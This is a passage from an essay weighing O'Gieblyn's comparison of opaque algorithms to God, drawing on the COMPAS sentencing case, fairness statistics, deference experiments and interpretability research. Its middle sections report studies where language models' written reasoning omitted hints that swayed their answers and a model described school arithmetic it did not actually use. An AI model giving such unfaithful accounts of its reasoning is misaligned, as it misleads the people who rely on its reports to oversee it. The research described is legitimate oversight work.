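| Rated low-risk | 500, of whom 100 reoffend | 800, of whom 160 reoffend |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 680 |
| Do not reoffend but were rated high-risk | 100 (20%) | 40 (6%) |

A high-risk rating means an 80% chance of reoffending in either group, and a low-risk rating means 20%. Yet people in group A who don't reoffend are more than three times as likely to have been rated high-risk as those in the other group. No program can make its ratings mean the same thing in both groups and also give non-reoffenders in each group the same chance of a high-risk rating, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or its high-risk ratings are never wrong. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. A computer could prove that a program satisfies either definition, but somebody would have to supply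 the definition first, just as a proof checker has to be given the statement of the theorem.

O'Gieblyn told Nautilus that machines are too rigid to choose a definition for people and only reflect people's existing beliefs back at them. Claims like this about what machines can't do have tended to turn out wrong. Her argument from duty is stronger, because it would hold however good a machine's moral reasoning became. People could still weigh an AI's argument for one definition as they would a philosopher's. They would neglect their duty only if they accepted the conclusion because an AI reached it.

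This is why automated alignment research alarmed her in 2023. Alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human values, and she said companies were pushing to "let AI decide how to best align AI with human values". She called the idea absurd and wanted as many people as possible involved instead. She also worried about the usual way of giving chatbots values, in which a company trains a model further to produce acceptable answers, because it lets a handful of firms decide what is acceptable.

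Her description treats choosing the values and finding a training method that reliably instils them as one job. In principle, an AI could do only the second without deciding how people should live, but the two are hard to separate in practice. "Be honest" and "be kind" sometimes conflict, and a researcher testing whether a model has learned both must decide what it should have done in those cases. If AI systems do most of that research, they will make many such decisions. People could review these decisions, but no program can check them the way it can check a proof.

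### Fromm, and whether algorithms can be mysteries too

O'Gieblyn thinks people have to make meaning themselves, and she told Publishers Weekly that they have a long history of looking elsewhere for it to avoid the work. She includes herself among them. When she developed writer's block while working on her book, she tried automatic writing with a hypnotist. She told Nautilus that people who want answers from a godlike AI are after something similar, a source of meaning outside their own experience. She said life is too varied for that to work, and cited Arendt's idea that people must think and then think again.

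Her essay ends with the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who held that ethics must be rooted in human nature and human interests, and that people can use the scientific search for objective reality to evade that responsibility. She concludes that a truly humanistic faith needs a God with limits. Fromm found such a God in the Hebrew Bible, and in *You Shall Be as Gods* (1966) he points to Abraham, who bargains with God over the fate of Sodom and tells God that the judge of all the earth must himself do justice. Unlike Job, Abraham gets answers. O'Gieblyn writes that believers in such a God give up the need for certainty and accept life as "an irreducible mystery".

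One reader, who worked through the essay online paragraph by paragraph, objected that it hadn't occurred to O'Gieblyn that people could accept the algorithms as irreducible mysteries too. This is a good objection, because she complains throughout the essay about systems that nobody can understand and then recommends living with mystery.

Her best reply has to be reconstructed from her other remarks. Accepting life as a mystery, in her sense, means admitting that nobody has the final answer, so people must keep arguing about how to live, but accepting a lending model as a mystery means letting its answer stand and no longer arguing. Life also has no owner, whereas a bank chose the model and can replace it. With this reply, she could worry little about a mysterious program that plays Go, and perhaps about one that finds tumours, as long as somebody keeps checking its results, but she would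 have to drop the suggestion that opacity is bad in itself.

The same reader had another idea, which O'Gieblyn would find harder to accept. Psychologists can study what makes people feel that their lives have meaning, so perhaps industry could supply that feeling at an affordable price. If it succeeded, the customers would feel no loss. O'Gieblyn could answer only that feeling one's life has meaning is different from working out what it means, and that working it out is worth the trouble. Data about the customers' feelings would not settle whether she is right.

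## Are the systems really unknowable, and do people really submit to them?

O'Gieblyn's courtroom example is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. A judge cited its scores when sending a man to prison. Nobody in the courtroom could explain how the program had arrived at them, because the company that sold it kept the formula secret. That secrecy is a different problem from the one O'Gieblyn describes.

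### The case of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report contained his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three of the program's scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison, or for how long. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", ruled out probation and imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

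Loomis appealed, partly because he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret, and lost. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that he could at least check the answers about his criminal record that went into the score and argue that the result was wrong. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The court required future reports to warn judges that the formula was secret and that nobody had yet tested the program on a Wisconsin population. It also barred judges from making a score the deciding factor. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

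Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that "this court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how the program worked, but got few answers. Northpointe, the company that made it, had offered to file a brief about the program's history and accuracy, but the court turned the offer down over Abrahamson's dissent. Northpointe was unlikely to reveal its formula, but the justices could have understood more than they did.

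The program also wasn't especially good at its job. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters compared the scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Of those whom the program had rated as medium or high risk, 61% reoffended, by which the reporters meant that they were arrested again. For violent crime the figure was only 20%. The general scores broke down by race as follows:

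| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders rated medium or high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated medium or high risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe's defence relies on the last row. ProPublica replied that judges may care most about that row, but that a defendant whom the program has wrongly marked as a future criminal sees things very differently.

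### Complicated or only secret?

Northpointe's staff could explain COMPAS, unlike the black boxes O'Gieblyn describes, which baffle even their creators. According to the company's handbook, the score for violent reoffending is the sum of five items, each multiplied by a weight. The score is lower for defendants who are older or were older at their first arrest, and higher for those with a history of violence, a history of breaking conditions, or trouble with work or education. The handbook omits the weights, but anyone who had them and the rules for scoring each item could calculate the result on paper.

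When an article in Science Advances put the number of inputs at 137, the company, by then called equivant, objected that nearly all of these belonged to a separate assessment of defendants' needs. The risk score had "six inputs only", according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*. This defense made the score's secrecy harder to justify.

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues Wang and Coker tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula from public records. They found that the scores did not fall with age in a straight line, although the handbook implied that they did. The company answered that the handbook's description was informal. "It is an equation!" the three replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), adding that "COMPAS is a black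 box because it is proprietary."

Rudin and her colleagues also dispute part of ProPublica's analysis and think the program may depend on race only through age and criminal history. The reporters had concluded that black defendants got higher scores even after allowing for those two factors, but they had assumed the wrong relationship between score and age. This dispute doesn't affect the error rates in the table, but a model that used only age would produce a similar gap.

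COMPAS isn't machine learning, as Rudin and colleagues point out, and it predicts new offences rather than imitating judges. O'Gieblyn's description of the courtroom systems on the podcast No Small Endeavor, as deep learning trained on past court decisions, is therefore wrong about COMPAS. Predicting reoffending accurately also doesn't seem to require an opaque system, although she presents opacity as necessary for accuracy. One rule that a computer derived from data predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge could memorise this rule, and similarly simple ones have done about as well as complicated models.

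Secrecy can still force people to defer to a program, even if they don't believe it is wiser than a human being. Suppose a defendant is 20 and has just finished drug treatment, which the score doesn't take into account. A judge who doesn't know how much the defendant's age raised the score can't tell how much the treatment ought to lower it. The judge can ignore the score or more or less accept it, but can't sensibly combine it with anything else.

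### The people behind the algorithm

Ian Bogost's *The Cathedral of Computation* (The Atlantic, January 2015) made the main objection to O'Gieblyn's comparison four years before she published it. Bogost, a technology writer and game designer, thought people had begun to treat computation as theology. He thought "algorithm" had become a sloppy name for arrangements of software, companies and human labour, and that people who talked about such an arrangement as one simple thing with a will of its own would regard whatever it did as inevitable. The Frailest Thing quotes his warning that "algorithmic culture" may be a polite name for "a corporate theocracy". Elezea's *Algorithms aren't gods* (2015) quotes his conclusion that the systems influence the world, "sometimes profoundly", without ruling it.

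In Loomis's case, Northpointe's staff wrote the formula and the company kept it secret. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose the program for the whole state in 2012, and four years later nobody had finished checking whether it worked there. A prosecutor urged the judge to use the scores in sentencing, despite the warning in the report, and the judge did. Comparing the result to the decree of an unknowable God makes it harder to see that each of these people could have acted differently.

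O'Gieblyn could reply that she criticizes the same attitude when she warns about the machine's "veneer of objectivity." Her point about bias also still holds after the correction about COMPAS. Arrests depend partly on where the police patrol and whom they stop, so a program that predicts arrests can reproduce prejudice without using data on anyone's race or any judge's ruling.

But Bogost thinks the mystery is mostly an illusion that suits the systems' owners, whereas O'Gieblyn thinks the owners don't understand the systems either. He is right about COMPAS, but she is much closer to the truth about the large language models behind today's chatbots. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, couldn't settle a dispute over one of Claude's answers by publishing a formula, because it has no formula that would show a person why Claude gave that answer.

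### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers have, however, begun to find out some of what happens inside. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how a small version of Claude did things such as adding 36 and 59. They worked roughly like this:

1. They trained a second network to stand in for parts of the first. It breaks the model's activity down into "features", each of which tends to become active for something people can recognise, such as a number ending in 6.
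2. For a single question, they traced which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer.
3. They went back to the original model, suppressed or swapped some of the features, and checked whether the output changed as their account predicted.

In the addition, two processes ran in parallel. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other added only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a final digit of 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

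When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to make 15 and carrying the 1 to the tens column. It had presumably learned this explanation from what people had written, and had separately learned during training to add by whatever means worked.

O'Gieblyn calls explanations of these systems intelligent guesses at best. The model's own explanation is not even that, and "narrative", the word used by the engineer in her account, fits it better. But the researchers' explanation is more than a guess, because they tested it by interfering with the model. So by 2025, researchers could decipher how a model had reached some of its conclusions.

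The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even then the stand-in network missed part of what the original was doing. Analyzing a question of a few dozen words could take hours. Someone whom a chatbot has advised to stop taking a medicine can't order that kind of investigation, so for practical purposes most answers remain as opaque as O'Gieblyn says.

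Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. Someone who read only the reasoning could not have told which accounts left out the hint. Newer models have since replaced both of these, and the percentages may not hold for them.

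Some of models' reports about themselves seem to depend on what is going on inside them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time, which is far too seldom to rely on.

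People also give poor accounts of what influenced them. The judge who sentenced Loomis said that COMPAS had made no difference, and the higher court accepted this. It may have been true, but nobody could test it by repeating the sentencing with a judge who had never seen the scores. A language model is easier to investigate in this one respect, because Chen and her colleagues could run the same question without the hint as often as they liked.

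### Do people defer?

O'Gieblyn's argument also depends on people submitting to these systems. Tom Johnson, a technical writer who runs a book club on AI, said while discussing her book in January 2026 that the more he uses AI, the more he leans "towards submitting, sadly". He felt "so feeble" because he had taken weeks to read a book that a program could analyse in a minute. According to his own transcript, he still checks the programs at work by running the same query, perhaps five times, until the answer stays the same. This shows only that the answer is consistent, since a program can give the same wrong answer five times.

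O'Gieblyn's professors recommended something close to feeling small before a greater mind, and two psychologists have tested whether that feeling makes people more willing to listen to AI. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight experiments with a total of 2,462 participants. The psychologists prompted some people to think about God, then offered participants recommendations from a person or an AI system on matters ranging from food to mutual funds and dental treatment. Those who had thought about God were more willing to consider the AI's advice. The psychologists proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes.

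The psychologists also tested whether people link God and AI because both are mysterious, which is roughly what O'Gieblyn's comparison would predict. They found no support for this explanation. On their account, people turned to the machine because they had lost some confidence in human advisers, not because it was inscrutable.

Even this much may not hold up, because Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) reported in the same journal, PNAS, that they could not reproduce the main effect. Until somebody settles the disagreement, the finding is weak evidence for or against her.

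Experiments that don't involve God give clearer but mixed evidence about whether people submit to algorithms. In a trial in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose, with suggestions from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others, even though all of them had taken a course on using AI critically. At least some of the time, they deferred to advice that their training should have led them to reject.

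American doctors made the opposite mistake in an earlier trial. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) let half of a group of 50 use GPT-4 while working through difficult cases. Those doctors scored 76% and the rest 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored around 90%. Some of the doctors using GPT-4 may not have known how to question it well. But its answers were available to them, and a doctor who had submitted to it completely would have done better.

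An older finding is harder to reconcile with the religious comparison. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, showed people an algorithm's forecasts alongside a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. Calvin taught believers to blame their own understanding when a divine decision looked wrong, whereas these people blamed the algorithm and gave up on it too soon.

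None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how years of reliance affect people, which is O'Gieblyn's greatest worry. They do show that people in the same profession can trust a system too much in one setting and too little in another. People sometimes submit, and whether they do probably depends on how the advice reaches them and whether they can check it.

### Demanding reasons, and keeping control

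In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union gave a customer in Austria much of what Wisconsin's supreme court had refused Loomis. A mobile-phone company had denied her a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. In case C-203/22, the court held that EU data-protection law entitles her to learn which of her data the agency used and how, in terms she can understand. Sending her the formula wouldn't be enough. An agency that pleads trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the agency's interests against the customer's.

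The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how different data would have changed the result. An agency can do this even with a network that nobody understands, by entering a higher income, leaving everything else unchanged and seeing what comes out. The answer is a fact about the program. It doesn't tell her why income should count for so much, and an agency with hundreds of possible changes to choose from could pick the least embarrassing one. But unlike God's reply to Job, it gives her something to correct or dispute.

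In November 2026, the heads of the AI companies disagreed over a much larger question of deference. Axios reported, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases it should. The report also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about leaving life-critical decisions to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, argued for keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

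Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its story. All these executives sell AI systems and have reason to sound reassuring. Still, their public statements differ sharply from the creed of submission that O'Gieblyn took from Harari, which nobody in the quarrel wanted to be seen defending.

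Amodei distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. COMPAS would be hard to place in either group, because it performed the narrow task of estimating whether a man would be arrested again, but the judge used that estimate in deciding whether the state should lock him up.
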